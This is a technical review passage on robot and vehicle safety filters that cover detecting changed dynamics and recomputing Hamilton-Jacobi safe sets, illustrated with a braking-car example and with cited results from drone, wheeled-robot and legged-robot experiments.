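In a hardware test, a robot was told to avoid an area surrounded by caution tape. With the instruction but no filter, the planner again hit an obstacle. With the filter, the robot went around the tape and reached its goal in 26 seconds, compared with 18 for a planner that drove straight through. Santos and colleagues give one result per method and scene, so the tests don't provide a failure rate. The robot also received the instruction at the start of each run, when the delay mattered least.

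More recent systems handle the words differently. *From Words to Safety* (2025) converts instructions into constraints using predefined templates, tracks the mentioned objects in three dimensions, and enforces the constraints with a filter that samples possible commands. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes a learned reachability filter that takes the text of the constraint as an input, so one filter can serve many constraints. The paper tests whether the filter enforces only the constraints in the text and whether it can handle constraints that were absent from its training.

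## Detecting a change in time

A robot learns of some changes directly, as when a person tells it to keep off a rug. It has to infer others, such as worn brakes, ice or a gust of wind, from its own motion, and it has to do so while some control response can still keep it safe.

The braking car has very little time for this. In the earlier example, its brakes weaken from 8 to 4 m/s² when it is 60 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, which leaves it 10 metres, or 0.5 seconds, to spare. Within that half-second the sensors have to pick up the fault, the software has to recognise it, and the brakes have to reach full force. If full braking starts later than that, the car hits the wall:

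| Full braking starts after | Speed at the wall |
|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0 m/s |
| 0.6 s | 4.0 m/s |
| 0.75 s | 6.3 m/s |
| 1.0 s | 8.9 m/s |
| 1.75 s | 14.1 m/s |

The last row shows the outdated filter, which brakes at 25 metres. If the delay exceeds the limit by only a tenth of a second, the car crashes at 4 m/s, because it needs the final two metres of the stop to lose its last 4 m/s.

More generally, a car that takes τ seconds to detect a fault and respond, and can then brake at a′, needs a distance of v²/(2a′) + vτ to stop after the fault occurs. At 20 m/s, every tenth of a second of detection time adds two metres to this distance.

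### Changes that show only under load

The half-second starts when the brakes weaken, but there may be no evidence of the change until later. A car with weak brakes coasts exactly like a car with good ones, so a monitor that measures only the motion can't distinguish them until the filter first brakes, at 25 metres.

The fault shows sooner when the car brakes harder. If the driver presses the pedal to a fraction p of its travel, the model predicts a deceleration of 8p m/s² but the car delivers 4p m/s², so after t seconds the speed differs from the prediction by 4pt m/s. If the speed sensor can reliably show a difference of 0.1 m/s, full braking reveals the fault in 0.025 seconds and a tenth of full braking reveals it in 0.25 seconds.

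Friction is also hard to detect until the car turns or brakes hard, because it has little effect on the car's motion before then. A gentle driver therefore gets almost no warning of a friction error, even one large enough to make the safety filter fail in the racing simulations. A drone's extra payload also can't be detected while its rotors are stopped. Wind is easier to detect because it pushes the drone whatever the controller commands.

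A system can test itself for changes. For example, a car approaching a wall can test its brakes by pressing them briefly 60 metres away. This carries little risk because it also slows the car. Testing the tyres' grip is riskier, because a turn sharp enough to reveal ice may also send the car off the road. Either result is valid only until conditions change again.

### Comparing predicted with observed motion

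The quadrotor framework of Fisac and colleagues monitors the model during ordinary operation. The software measures how fast the state is changing and subtracts the rate that the model predicts for the current command. The difference is a sample of the disturbance d at that state.

A statistical method called a Gaussian process uses these scattered samples to estimate the disturbance at every state, with a mean and a standard deviation. It assumes that neighbouring states have similar disturbances, so measurements at one height also help estimate the disturbance slightly below. The disturbance bound at each state is the range that should contain d with 95 per cent probability, and the reachability computation uses this bound.

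On the quadrotor, that computation took about two seconds, and Fisac and colleagues note that in other cases it can take minutes. They therefore added a faster check to run between computations. It uses the latest measurements to update a single probability:

λ(x) = P( d(x) lies inside the bound, given all measurements so far )

Right after a computation, λ is 0.95 everywhere. If λ at the current state falls below a chosen threshold, the safe controller takes over, even if V is still well above zero.

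For example, if the estimated disturbance at a state has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 m/s², the bound runs from −1.96 to 1.96 m/s². If new measurements leave the standard deviation unchanged but move the mean to 1 m/s², λ drops to 0.83, and if they move it to 2 m/s², λ drops to 0.48. With a threshold of 0.8, the safe controller would take over once the mean reached about 1.1 m/s², well before it left the bound.

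The confidence check once caught an error that the framework had introduced. A quadrotor began with a disturbance bound of ±1.5 m/s² and, after ten seconds of flight, replaced it with one learned from its own data. The data contained too few measurements, and the new safe set was too large. The quadrotor then repeatedly measured disturbances near the edge of the new bound, and each time the check activated the safe controller, which kept the quadrotor from descending. A third safe set, based on twenty seconds of data, was between the first two in size, and the check did not activate the safe controller again.

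In the fan experiment described earlier, the same check kept the drone out of the disturbed air. The disturbance built up gradually, so the first discrepancies appeared while the drone still had height to spare. A motor that suddenly lost half its thrust would give no such warning. Old data can also slow detection. A Gaussian process that depends only on the state still gives weight to measurements from before a change. Fisac and colleagues suggest adding time as an input so that older measurements gradually lose weight.

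The guarantee that comes with λ is weak because it covers only the current state, where the safe controller keeps V from falling with a probability of at least λ. Fisac and colleagues also derived a stronger condition, based on the probability that the bound holds along a whole contour of V. Evaluating it requires a joint probability over many states, and the available numerical methods could handle only about 25 states at once, so the experiments used the local check.

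### Acting safely for every model that still fits

A system does not need to detect a change quickly if it was already prepared for that change. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) starts with a set of candidate models instead of one. Each model has its own equations of motion and its own rule for which actions are allowed, and a theorem prover has checked that the rule keeps the system safe if the equations are right.

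At every step, the software compares the latest motion with each model and discards the models that could not have produced it. It then permits only actions that are safe under every remaining model. If one of the initial models is accurate and some action is always safe under every remaining model, the system never enters an unsafe state.

Late detection then reduces performance but not safety. Suppose the car has two candidate models, one in which its brakes decelerate it at 8 m/s² and one in which they manage only 4 m/s². At 20 m/s, it stays at least 50 metres from the wall until it has evidence that the brakes are good. One firm press on the pedal provides that evidence, and the car may then approach to 25 metres at the same speed.

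Fulton and Platzer also describe an active version that gives priority to actions for which the models predict different outcomes, as long as those actions are safe under every remaining model. They prove that it eventually eliminates all the wrong models if each wrong model can be exposed by such an action in every state. In the car example, braking meets this condition while the car is moving, but a hard turn near the edge of a possibly icy road does not, because it would be unsafe under the model for ice.

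The method was tested in a simulation of adaptive cruise control, in which the car's response to each acceleration command was off by an unknown factor. The factor was constant within an episode but could change between episodes. Over 1,000 training episodes, the method had 204 fewer crashes than an earlier method from the same group, and it caused no safety violations.

The proof covers a condition that is unknown but constant, so it does not cover brakes that fail during the drive. Once the car has braked at 8 m/s², the algorithm discards the model for 4 m/s². If the brakes then weaken, the next press on the pedal contradicts the only model left, leaving no models. The published algorithm allows an action if every remaining model allows it. With no models left, every action meets this condition, so the algorithm stops restricting the car just when its last model has failed. Fulton and Platzer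 restore the full set of models when the car moves on to a new subtask, such as from a junction to a pedestrian crossing. A car whose brakes can fail at any time would have to restore it continually.

### Ranking thousands of models over a tenth of a second

AL-Sunni and colleagues published the LBA-CBF ("look-back adaptive" CBF) algorithm in October 2026. It keeps a bank of models with different values for quantities such as wind force, drag and payload. It ranks all of them again at every control step and never permanently discards one.

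For each model j, the software takes the previous measured state and the command that followed, predicts the present state, and computes the squared prediction error e. The model's score at step k is the sum of its last W errors:

E_j(k) = e_j(k − W + 1) + … + e_j(k)

A model counts as plausible if its score is within a tolerance η of the lowest score in the bank. The filter then picks the command closest to the ordinary controller's command among those that satisfy the control barrier condition for every plausible model. It enforces the condition for only the best-fitting model when η is zero, and for every model in the bank when η is very large.

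The scores use a window of the last W steps, so W steps after a change they contain no data from before it. In the main simulation W was 5, at 50 steps a second, so the window lasted 0.1 seconds. The car travels two metres in that time, which leaves 0.4 seconds of its half-second for everything else. A longer window averages out more sensor noise but keeps data from the old conditions for longer.

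The car example also shows what the algorithm does when it has no evidence to tell its models apart. Suppose it has a bank of five models, with maximum braking from 4 to 8 m/s², each using its own V as the barrier function. While the car coasts, all five predict the same motion, so their scores tie and all five are plausible, even with η at zero. At 60 metres, the weakest model has a margin of 10 metres, and the gentle barrier filter from earlier lets that margin fall by at most 10 metres per second. Because the weakest model is still plausible, the filter has to respect this limit by pressing the pedal halfway, which also tests the brakes. The strongest brakes would slow the car at 4 m/s² and the weakest at 2, so after 0.1 seconds the predicted speeds differ by 0.2 m/s and the scores separate.

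If the brakes turn out to be good, the car goes back to coasting. A tenth of a second later, the window contains only coasting and the models fit equally well again, so the car would keep tapping its brakes throughout the approach. Light braking is more dangerous for the method than no braking, because the models then predict slightly different speeds and sensor noise can determine which one fits best. A tolerance above zero keeps models in the set if they fit almost as well as the best one.

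AL-Sunni and colleagues tested the algorithm on the obstacle course described earlier, where a simulated drone carries an extra payload through a reversing side wind. The bank held 11,341 models. None had exactly the true wind, drag or payload, and the range of wind forces extended to 4.7 times the true value. Each filter flew from the same 26 random starting points:

| Filter | Avoided all obstacles | Also reached the goal |
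|---|---|---|
| Given the true values | 100% | 100% |
| LBA-CBF | 100% | 100% |
| Robust adaptive filter | 88% | 88% |
| L1 adaptive filter | 69% | 62% |
| Disturbance observer | 62% | 62% |
| Fixed worst-case bounds | 100% | 0% |
| Fixed model | 46% | 0% |

Even a perfect score in 26 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of about 11 per cent. Raising η made the flights more cautious. Across this course and randomly altered versions of it, the median closest distance to an obstacle rose from 16.7 centimetres with η at zero to 26.7 centimetres at the highest value tested.

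Slow detection probably doesn't explain why the other adaptive filters did worse. The disturbance observer and the L1 filter both smooth their estimates over about 0.03 seconds, which is shorter than the LBA-CBF window. But they treat every discrepancy as an outside force, which is wrong for a payload because its effect changes with the thrust. The LBA-CBF bank included payload as a separate quantity. The comparison therefore tests whether a filter has the right kind of model at least as much as how quickly it detects a change.

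Every collision under the three rival adaptive methods happened after no command satisfied the filter's conditions and the software fell back on the ordinary controller. A better emergency response might have raised their scores.

On a small real drone, a Crazyflie 2.1, the algorithm ranked 250,000 combinations of wind force using a window of three steps. With a fixed model, the drone hovered safely beside an obstacle in a fan's airstream for about eight seconds. With the algorithm, it hovered safely for more than twice as long. In another test, a weight swinging from a rope constantly changed the force on the drone, but the filter still kept the drone outside the safety limit. The researchers then cut the rope in flight to impose an abrupt change, and report that the filter adapted to this too.

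The same method supplied the tyre model for a small race car, which completed six laps on slippery plastic tyres and five on rubber ones. The car slid a good deal in both tests, which constantly produced evidence about the tyres that gentle driving would not. Both the drone and race car experiments set η to zero, so they tested fast adaptation but not the protection gained by guarding against several plausible models.

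### The conditions behind the LBA-CBF proof

AL-Sunni and colleagues prove that the algorithm keeps the system safe, in the worst case and at every step, if four conditions hold.

- At every moment, the bank contains a sufficiently cautious model, one that is no more optimistic about the barrier condition than the real system is, whatever the command.
- The tolerance η is large enough to keep that model in the plausible set.
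- Some permitted command satisfies the barrier condition for all plausible models.
- The change itself does not make the current state unsafe, in the sense explained earlier for barrier functions that need an intermediate function.

The bank can contain a more cautious model instead of one that matches the real conditions exactly. For a side wind, a model with a stronger wind towards the obstacle is more cautious under every command. Tyre grip is harder to cover because a model that assumes too little grip is not always more cautious, as the racing simulations showed.

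Choosing η is the least satisfactory part. Nobody can know during operation how well the cautious model will score, so AL-Sunni and colleagues set η by experiment. Only an η large enough to include the entire bank is certain to satisfy the second condition. But the more models the filter must satisfy, the more likely it is that no command satisfies them all, which is the problem adaptation was supposed to solve.

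If the car's brakes weaken at 30 metres, the fourth condition fails however fast the ranking is. If they weaken at 60 metres, the state is still safe at that moment, but the third condition fails unless the filter responds within the half-second.

### Widening the margin without a diagnosis

Some filters measure the error in their recent predictions and keep the system farther from danger when that error is larger, without identifying what has changed.

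Lu, Gosain and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning in the Real World via Adaptive Shielding with Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, built such a filter for a Turtlebot 2, a small wheeled robot learning by trial and error. The filter starts from an approximate model and becomes more conservative where the model's errors affect safety. They report that the robot could learn in the real world with minimal human intervention, but this practical result does not bound the number of failures.

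In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) adjust the threshold of a learned Hamilton-Jacobi filter that works from camera images. A neural network estimates the value that will follow from the ordinary controller's next action. After the action, the software estimates the value again from the new image. If the first estimate was higher, it overstated safety, and the software adds the difference to a record of past errors. The filter's margin is a quantile of that record, a level that a chosen share of past errors did not exceed.

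The share is adjustable. If α is the error rate that the designer accepts, the software works with a varying rate α_t, sets the margin at the 1 − α_t quantile, and updates the rate after each step:

α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(α − err_t)

Here err_t is 1 if the latest error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise, and λ is a step size (unrelated to the confidence λ used by Fisac and colleagues). With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, each miss lowers α_t by 0.04, which widens the margin, and each success raises it by 0.01. If α_t gets close enough to zero, the margin becomes infinite and the learned safe controller takes over.

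In the long run, the share of misses is then at most α. If α_t starts at 0.2, the share over T steps can exceed α by at most 17/T, so at most 21.7 per cent of predictions miss over 1,000 steps. The theorem holds without assumptions about what changed or why.

But a long-run rate is a poor guide to any particular half-second. At 50 steps a second, the car in the example takes 150 steps to reach the wall from 60 metres, and the half-second in which it has to react is 25 of them. A filter could be wrong for all 25 and still miss in only 17 per cent of the 150 steps, within its target of 20 per cent. This could happen with the settings above. After a long period without errors, α_t can rise above 1, which removes the extra margin, and it then takes at least 25 consecutive misses to bring α_t back to zero.

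Huriot and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that had to reach goals among fixed and movable obstacles, with 25 runs per setting:

| Switching rule | Unsafe steps per 1,000 | Goals reached per run |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 287.2 | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 1.16 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.5 | 54.1 | 0.96 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.2 | 36.0 | 1.20 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.1 | 19.9 | 0.80 |

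The adaptive rule reduced unsafe steps by up to a factor of seven, and it lowered performance only slightly more than the fixed filter did. The difference was smaller in a simpler task, where a simulated car under random disturbances to both speed and steering took 3.4 unsafe steps per run with the fixed threshold and 2.4 with the adaptive one.

In these tests, a step counts as "unsafe" when the network's own value is too low, whether or not the car hits something. If the network is wrong about two successive images in the same way, the error record stays empty. A coasting car with weak brakes would produce this pattern, because the network's values would be based on good brakes both before and after each step. Huriot and colleagues also state that their method only decides when to switch to the safe controller and does not certify that controller.

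A third design combines a wider margin with an estimate of the dynamics. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) represents the robot's motion as a weighted sum of functions that a neural network learned beforehand. The software fits the weights to recent movements by least squares, so it can adapt without retraining.

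When the robot comes near a hazard, the shield samples several actions from the ordinary controller and predicts the next state for each. It subtracts a margin based on recent prediction errors, set so that errors should exceed it in only 2 per cent of steps. It then chooses among the actions that still look safe. If none do, it takes the one with the best score.

Kwon and colleagues trained simulated robots with gravity, mass, friction and other parameters between 0.3 and 1.7 on a common scale, then tested them with more obstacles and with values from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5. The shield, combined with a training method that discourages risky behaviour, balanced reward and safety better than six other methods, even though those methods received the true parameter values. The shield checked actions in 7 to 29 per cent of steps and increased running time by 5 to 45 per cent. The parameters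 changed only between episodes, so the tests don't show how well the shield works when they change during an episode.

The theorem behind this shield bounds the average share of unsafe steps by δ + ε(1 − δ), where δ is the rate at which prediction errors exceed the margin and ε accounts for steps at which the shield has no safe action to choose. If δ is 2 per cent and ε is zero, up to 20 steps in 1,000 may be unsafe on average. If ε is 10 per cent and δ stays the same, the limit rises to 118. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteeing an ε of zero would require complete knowledge of the dynamics.

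A limit on the average may be adequate for a robot that brushes against a soft obstacle and carries on, but not for the car, because one collision ends the drive. The proofs for LBA-CBF and the verified models rule out every failure, but only if their assumptions about the available models hold. The conformal methods need much weaker assumptions but allow some failures.

### When no model fits

LBA-CBF has no built-in way to recognise a change that is missing from its bank of models, because it compares each model with the best one. If all 11,341 models predict badly, the least bad still counts as plausible, and the filter relies on it. An engineer could add an alarm for when even the lowest score is unusually high, but the system would then need a way to respond.

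Fisac and colleagues hand control to the safe controller computed from the existing model. The controller applies its full response instead of the smallest sufficient correction, because the full response gives the greatest predicted rise in V and so leaves more room for error. This works if the model is wrong about the strength of the disturbance but right about the direction of the correction. In the crossed-wires example, the model is wrong about the direction, so the full response would push the system towards failure.

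Another option is to keep a simple fallback manoeuvre, such as stopping, available at all times. In *SAFTER*, Cinun and Hu (2026) built a filter for a four-legged robot that allows a command only if the robot could still stop afterwards without a collision. At each step, the filter simulates the stop and checks 20 moments along it against 120 laser readings, giving 2,400 conditions. It combines these into one condition that it can solve directly, so the whole calculation takes about 2.5 milliseconds, compared with 31 for a filter that handles the conditions separately.

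The robot's controller was trained on five obstacle layouts and tested in simulation on three others. The share of runs that ended in a collision or a fall was 1.2 per cent on the layout most like the training ones, 11.4 per cent on a layout with narrower passages, and 38.6 per cent on the most different one. In these simulations, only the layout differed from training, and the robot's dynamics stayed the same. A physical robot succeeded in 22 of 30 attempts on one real course and 23 of 30 on another.

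The stopping manoeuvre did not always work, since the controller still made a large difference to the failure rate. On the hardest layout, controllers trained by other methods failed 20.6 to 98 per cent of the time with the same filter calculation. Cinun and Hu's safety proof covers only a simplified model of the robot, assumes that the filter corrects it continuously, and applies only at the sampled moments of the stop. The real filter acts ten times a second on a legged robot whose laser has a range of at most five metres.

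A change in the dynamics makes the fallback even less reliable, because the manoeuvre usually depends on the part that has changed. The car's fallback is to brake, and a check that assumes braking at 8 m/s² will pass stops that are impossible with weak brakes. If the car takes 0.3 seconds to decide that no model fits and then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs 56 metres of free road to be sure of stopping. It must keep that distance even before there is any sign of trouble.

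Some systems can't stop. For an aircraft, the closest equivalent is steady flight. When Nabi and colleagues removed the whole tail from their simulated jet, it had hardly any steady flight states left to return to.

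## Recomputing the safe set during operation

Once a system has detected a change and estimated its size, it can solve the Hamilton-Jacobi equation again with the new dynamics, control limits, disturbance bound or failure set. The standard solver discards the old value function and starts from l, the present distance to failure. A warm start instead begins from the old value function, which may be close to the new one if the change is small.

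### Two theorems about the starting function

Let k be the starting function. Once the solver has covered a horizon of τ seconds, its value at a state x is

V_k(x, τ) = minimum over γ of the maximum over u of min { lowest l along the path, k at the end of the path }

As before, γ is the rule by which the disturbance responds to the control. The standard method is the case k = l.

Herbert and colleagues prove that if the solver converges, the answer is either correct or overcautious, whatever the starting function k was. The only possible error is to classify safe states as unsafe. The solver lowers k to l wherever k is higher, so k at the end of a path never exceeds l there. V_k therefore never exceeds the value from the standard start for the same horizon.

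The answer is also provably exact if the solver starts from a function k that is at or above the true value function everywhere. Starting from the true value function leaves it unchanged, and a higher start can't give a lower result, so V_k never falls below the true values. By the previous theorem, it can't end above them either.

After a safety-decreasing change, the old value function is at or above the new one everywhere, by the ordering argument given earlier, so a warm start from it gives the exact answer. After a safety-enhancing change, the old value function is too low, and the solver may not be able to raise it all the way. In the extreme case, the starting function is −10 at every state. Its gradient is zero, so the Hamiltonian is zero, the function never changes, and the solver labels every state unsafe. Herbert and colleagues had to search hard to find such failures. In almost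 all their tests, the solver reached the exact answer, even from a function made of randomly placed circles.

### How much time a warm start saves

The braking car shows why the saving can be small. When its brakes weaken from 8 to 4 m/s², the boundary of the safe set at 20 m/s has to move from 25 to 50 metres from the wall. After τ seconds of horizon, a warm start puts the boundary at 25 + 10τ − τ² metres, and the standard start puts it at 20τ − 2τ² metres:

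| Horizon covered | Boundary, warm start | Boundary, standard start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 25 m | 0 m |
| 1 s | 34 m | 18 m |
| 2 s | 41 m | 32 m |
| 3 s | 46 m | 42 m |
| 4 s | 49 m | 48 m |
| 5 s | 50 m | 50 m |

The warm start always has half the error of the standard start, but both need a five-second horizon to reach the right answer because the weakened car takes five seconds to stop. If the solver accepts an error of one metre, the warm start finishes after 4.0 seconds of horizon, compared with 4.3 for the standard start.

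Herbert and colleagues measured similar savings on their example of a point that must avoid a band. They also found two cases in which the warm start was slower:

| Change | From scratch | Warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Wider failure band | 6.4 s | 6.0 s |
| Weaker controls | 6.5 s | 6.0 s |
| Larger disturbance bound | 21.4 s | 7.7 s |
| Narrower failure band | 6.0 s | 9.3 s |
| Stronger controls | 6.8 s | 6.1 s |
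| Smaller disturbance bound | 6.0 s | 11.7 s |

In both slow cases, the change makes the system safer, so the old tube is too large and the old value function can be farther from the new one than l is. The slower computation has little effect on safety because these updates can wait.

The larger test used a quadcopter model with ten state variables, split into two subsystems with four variables each and one with two. During flight, the quadcopter's mass rose from 5 to 5.25, as if it had picked up a package, and the bound on the horizontal wind rose from 1 to 1.5. The warm start took about 2.8 hours on a desktop computer, compared with 3.7 hours from scratch. An older method, which guarantees convergence from any starting values by discounting the future, had not finished after 18 hours. The warm-started results are "exact" only up to numerical error, and their values still differed from the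 reference solution by up to 0.189 in the horizontal subsystems.

When the mass and wind bound fell slightly instead, the two methods took almost the same time, 0.67 and 0.68 hours. But the warm start also had the advantage that every intermediate result was safe to use.

Taking 2.8 hours to compute a new safe set is too slow for use in flight. In *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Herbert, Choi and colleagues (2021) split a similar ten-variable model into subsystems and sped up the computation by solving on a coarse grid first. With 50 points per axis, the full model would have needed almost 10¹⁷ grid points, while each four-variable subsystem needed about six million. The coarse solution became the starting function for the fine grid, which the theorems allow because any starting function leads to a safe or overcautious answer.

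On a 2015 laptop, updating the safe set for a new wind bound took 3.1 hours with the decomposition alone. Warm starting cut this to 22 minutes, and the coarse grid cut it to about 2 minutes. Warm starting saved far more here than in the 2019 quadcopter test. Only the disturbance bound changed here, and warm starting had also saved the most time for that kind of change on the small example. With the flight simulation running on the same computer, an update took 206.6 seconds on average.

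After a fan switched on, updating the safe set for a two-variable model of a drone's vertical motion took 0.71 seconds, compared with 2.43 seconds to recompute it from scratch. The faster update made little difference to how soon the drone had its new safe set, because collecting wind data and fitting the disturbance model took most of the time. The fan blew upwards, which helped keep the drone off the ground. Once the disturbance model accounted for this, the software let the drone fly low again.

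### Updating while the robot moves

The computations above produce one new safe set after one change. *Refining Control Barrier Functions through Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Tonkens and Herbert, 2022) introduces RefineCBF, a warm-started solver that can keep running during operation. It can start from any candidate barrier function, including one written by hand or a neural network trained for other conditions.

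In Tonkens and Herbert's cruise-control example, a car with a target speed of 24 m/s follows a slower one. The starting function ignores air drag and rolling resistance, which help the car to brake, so it is safe but overcautious. When they stopped the solver halfway, the filter still worked with the warm-started function. The function computed from l was unsafe at that point because its time horizon covered only part of the braking manoeuvre.

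In Tonkens and colleagues' 2026 version, the solver runs in a loop beside the safety filter. At each pass, it updates the value at every grid point, reads any sensor-reported changes to U, D or L, and sends the current value function to the filter. The filter uses the latest function whether or not the solver has converged.

The 2022 paper stated that every pass leaves the function at least as safe as before. The 2026 paper no longer makes this claim for arbitrary starting functions. The solver assigns each state a value based on the best state the system can reach from it. If the starting function gives too high a value to an unsafe region, the solver also raises the values of states from which the system can enter that region, so the error can spread before it disappears.

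A variant called SafeAdapt-RefineCBF prevents this by working in two phases. While shrinking, it updates each value by

h_new = h + Δ · min { 0, H }

where h is the current function, H is its Hamiltonian and Δ is the time step. Values can therefore fall but never rise. This continues until the function stops changing, at which point its safe set contains no false-positive states. The algorithm then switches to the ordinary update, which can expand the set again. Tonkens and colleagues prove that once the set is safe, further ordinary updates keep it safe as long as conditions stay the same. A new safety-decreasing change sends the algorithm back to the shrinking phase.

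The shrinking phase isn't always needed. If the solver starts from the exact old value function and the only change is safety-decreasing, the ordinary update can't raise any value either. The phase matters when the solver starts from a rough candidate, when several changes have opposite effects, or when a second change arrives before the solver has finished with the first. The algorithm suits conditions that stay constant for a while after each change. If they change continuously, it may never finish the shrinking phase.

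### Updating only near the boundary

Both versions of RefineCBF recompute the whole grid at every pass, even if an obstacle has affected only one corner. To avoid this, Tonkens, Toofanian and colleagues (2023) developed HJ-Patch in *Patching Approximately Safe Value Functions Leveraging Local Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*. HJ-Patch relies on Nagumo's theorem, mentioned earlier. To show that a system can stay in a set, it's enough to check that some control keeps h from falling at every point on the boundary.

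HJ-Patch therefore starts with the grid points where h is close to zero and repeats three steps:

1. It computes H at these points and lowers h wherever H is negative.
2. It drops the points whose values did not fall.
3. It adds the neighbours of the points whose values did fall, because their gradients may have changed, and keeps only those close to the current boundary.

When no points remain, the boundary is safe to within the accuracy of the grid. The result is the largest part of the starting safe set where the control can keep the system indefinitely.

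The 2023 tests started from faulty value functions in unchanging surroundings, so they measure the computation needed to repair errors rather than to follow a change. In a cruise-control problem with two state variables, the researchers deliberately damaged a value function near its boundary, and 51 of 100 test runs failed. After they patched the function, none failed, and the repair took less than 1 per cent of the updates that the full-grid method needed.

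With more variables, the grid had to be coarser and neither method removed every failure. The table shows the results for two quadcopter models, each flown by a controller that always failed without a filter in the four-variable case:

| Value function | Unsafe runs, four variables | Hamiltonians computed | Unsafe runs, six variables | Hamiltonians computed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, unrepaired | 66.1% | – | 2.3% | – |
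| Full-grid repair | 2.0% | 95 million | 6.1% | 1.6 billion |
| HJ-Patch | 4.4% | 7.3 million | 0.5% | 16 million |

On the six-variable model, the full-grid repair made this controller less safe than it had been with the unrepaired function. With a second controller, the full-grid repair reduced unsafe runs from 57.3 to 16.2 per cent, and HJ-Patch reduced them to 0.7 per cent. Tonkens and colleagues suspect that the coarse grid causes the remaining failures. The theorems assume a grid fine enough to give reliable values between its points, but with six variables, such a grid would have taken too much computation for the comparison.

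How much computation HJ-Patch saves depends on how local the error is. A crate on the floor affects only the states from which the robot could hit it, and HJ-Patch can leave the rest of the boundary unchanged. Weaker brakes affect the car at every speed, so the 2026 version of HJ-Patch reactivates all the points near the boundary and has to follow the boundary as it moves.

HJ-Patch also can't enlarge a safe set. If the crate disappears or the brakes recover, the robot is still restricted to the smaller set, and it needs RefineCBF or a new starting function to regain the states it lost.

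### Tests with new obstacles and wind

In the 2026 simulations, a wheeled robot with a limited-range laser scanner discovered obstacles as it drove. Its model has four state variables, two for position and one each for speed and heading. The filter ran 50 times a second, while the solver completed one to three passes a second on a desktop computer with an RTX 3090 graphics card. Tonkens and colleagues don't state the grid size, so the solver's speed is hard to compare with that of other solvers.

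Recomputing the safe set from scratch for each new obstacle was too slow, and the robot collided. It also collided when the software combined a separate safe set for each obstacle. This method treats a state between two obstacles as safe if the robot can avoid each one separately, even if avoiding one leads into the other. RefineCBF was fast enough on the graphics card but not on an ordinary processor. HJ-Patch ran on an ordinary processor and kept the robot safe in nine of ten runs. In the tenth, two successive updates reached the filter late, which may explain the failure.

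In the hardware tests, the solver ran on a desktop with an RTX 4090 and completed two to five passes a second. The comparison robot used the same filter but received no information about changes after the start.

| Test | With updates | Without updates |
|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter, hidden obstacle | 10 of 10 safe | 0 of 10 safe |
| Quadcopter, fan in a narrow passage | 9 of 10 safe | 0 of 10 safe |

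In the first test, a second obstacle hung behind a large block, out of the drone's view. The software treated unseen space as free, whereas Bajcsy and colleagues treated it as occupied. Discovering the obstacle was therefore a safety-decreasing change. The solver converged again in under two seconds, and the drone still had room to turn away. It would not have had enough room if the obstacle had been closer to the block or the drone had been faster. Even ten safe runs out of ten are compatible with a true failure rate of about 26 per cent.

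In the fan test, the software used the variant that shrinks the set first. The safe set grew from a small region around the drone's starting point, shrank a little when the drone met the wind, and then grew again. Tonkens and colleagues suspect that uneven airflow caused the one failure.

They also knocked a block into the path of a real wheeled robot three seconds into its run. The robot backed away and found another route when it had updates, but hit the block when it didn't. The results were consistent over five trials.

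The robots in these tests had unusually good information. A motion-capture system measured their positions, and the researchers simulated the sensors that reported obstacles and wind. They had also measured the disturbance bounds for different fan speeds beforehand, so the drone did not have to estimate the wind's maximum strength from its own motion. The tests therefore show that the solver can keep up with some changes once it has the correct inputs. In the 2021 simulations by Herbert and colleagues, getting those inputs took longer than the two-variable computation.

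### Adjusting a reachable set without solving again

El-Kebir and colleagues avoid solving the Hamilton-Jacobi equation during operation. They start with a precomputed forward reachable set, which contains every state the intact system could be in at a given time. After a change, the software calculates how far the old and new trajectories can drift apart when both start from the same state and the new control follows the old one as closely as its limits allow.

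If the software removes every state within that distance of the set's edge, the changed system can still reach all the states that remain. This smaller set is useful for planning an emergency route. If the software instead expands the set by that distance, the result contains every state the changed system might reach. Other vehicles need this larger set to keep clear.

Take a system with the dynamics

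dx/dt = x + u

where u ranges from −1 to 1. Suppose that the changes in the controls and the dynamics together alter the right-hand side by at most 0.1. If δ is the gap between the old and new trajectories, then

dδ/dt ≤ δ + 0.1, with δ = 0 at the start

and so δ ≤ 0.1(eᵗ − 1). The gap is at most 0.64 at t = 2 and 5.4 at t = 4. It grows exponentially because the x in the dynamics amplifies whatever gap already exists.

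In this example the reachable set grows just as fast. Starting from zero, the intact system can reach any value between −6.4 and 6.4 at t = 2, and the software trims this range to ±5.75. If the whole error comes from a drop in the control limit from 1 to 0.9, the trimmed set is exactly the weakened system's reachable set. But an absolute error of 5.4 may still be far too large for steering between two obstacles.

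The bound also depends on how the analyst describes the change. The general method of El-Kebir and colleagues adds errors in the dynamics as a separate term. If that term includes all of the 0.1, their inequality gives a bound of 0.1teᵗ, which is 1.5 at t = 2 and 21.8 at t = 4. Their formula for expanding the set is even looser because it allows the old and new controls to point in opposite directions. With control limits of 1 and 0.9, the controls can differ by 1.9, which raises the bound at t = 2 from 0.64 to 12.1.

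For the braking car, the method works for slight wear but not for a serious fault. After t seconds, a car with good brakes that started at 20 m/s can have any speed from 20 − 8t to 20 m/s. If the car loses 5 per cent of its braking, its speed can differ from that of a car with good brakes by up to 0.4t m/s. The method trims that much from both ends of the range, even though weak brakes don't affect the car's ability to coast at the top speed. This leaves 90 per cent of the range, although the car can still reach 95 per cent of it. If the car loses half its braking, the difference can reach 4t m/s, and trimming both ends leaves nothing.

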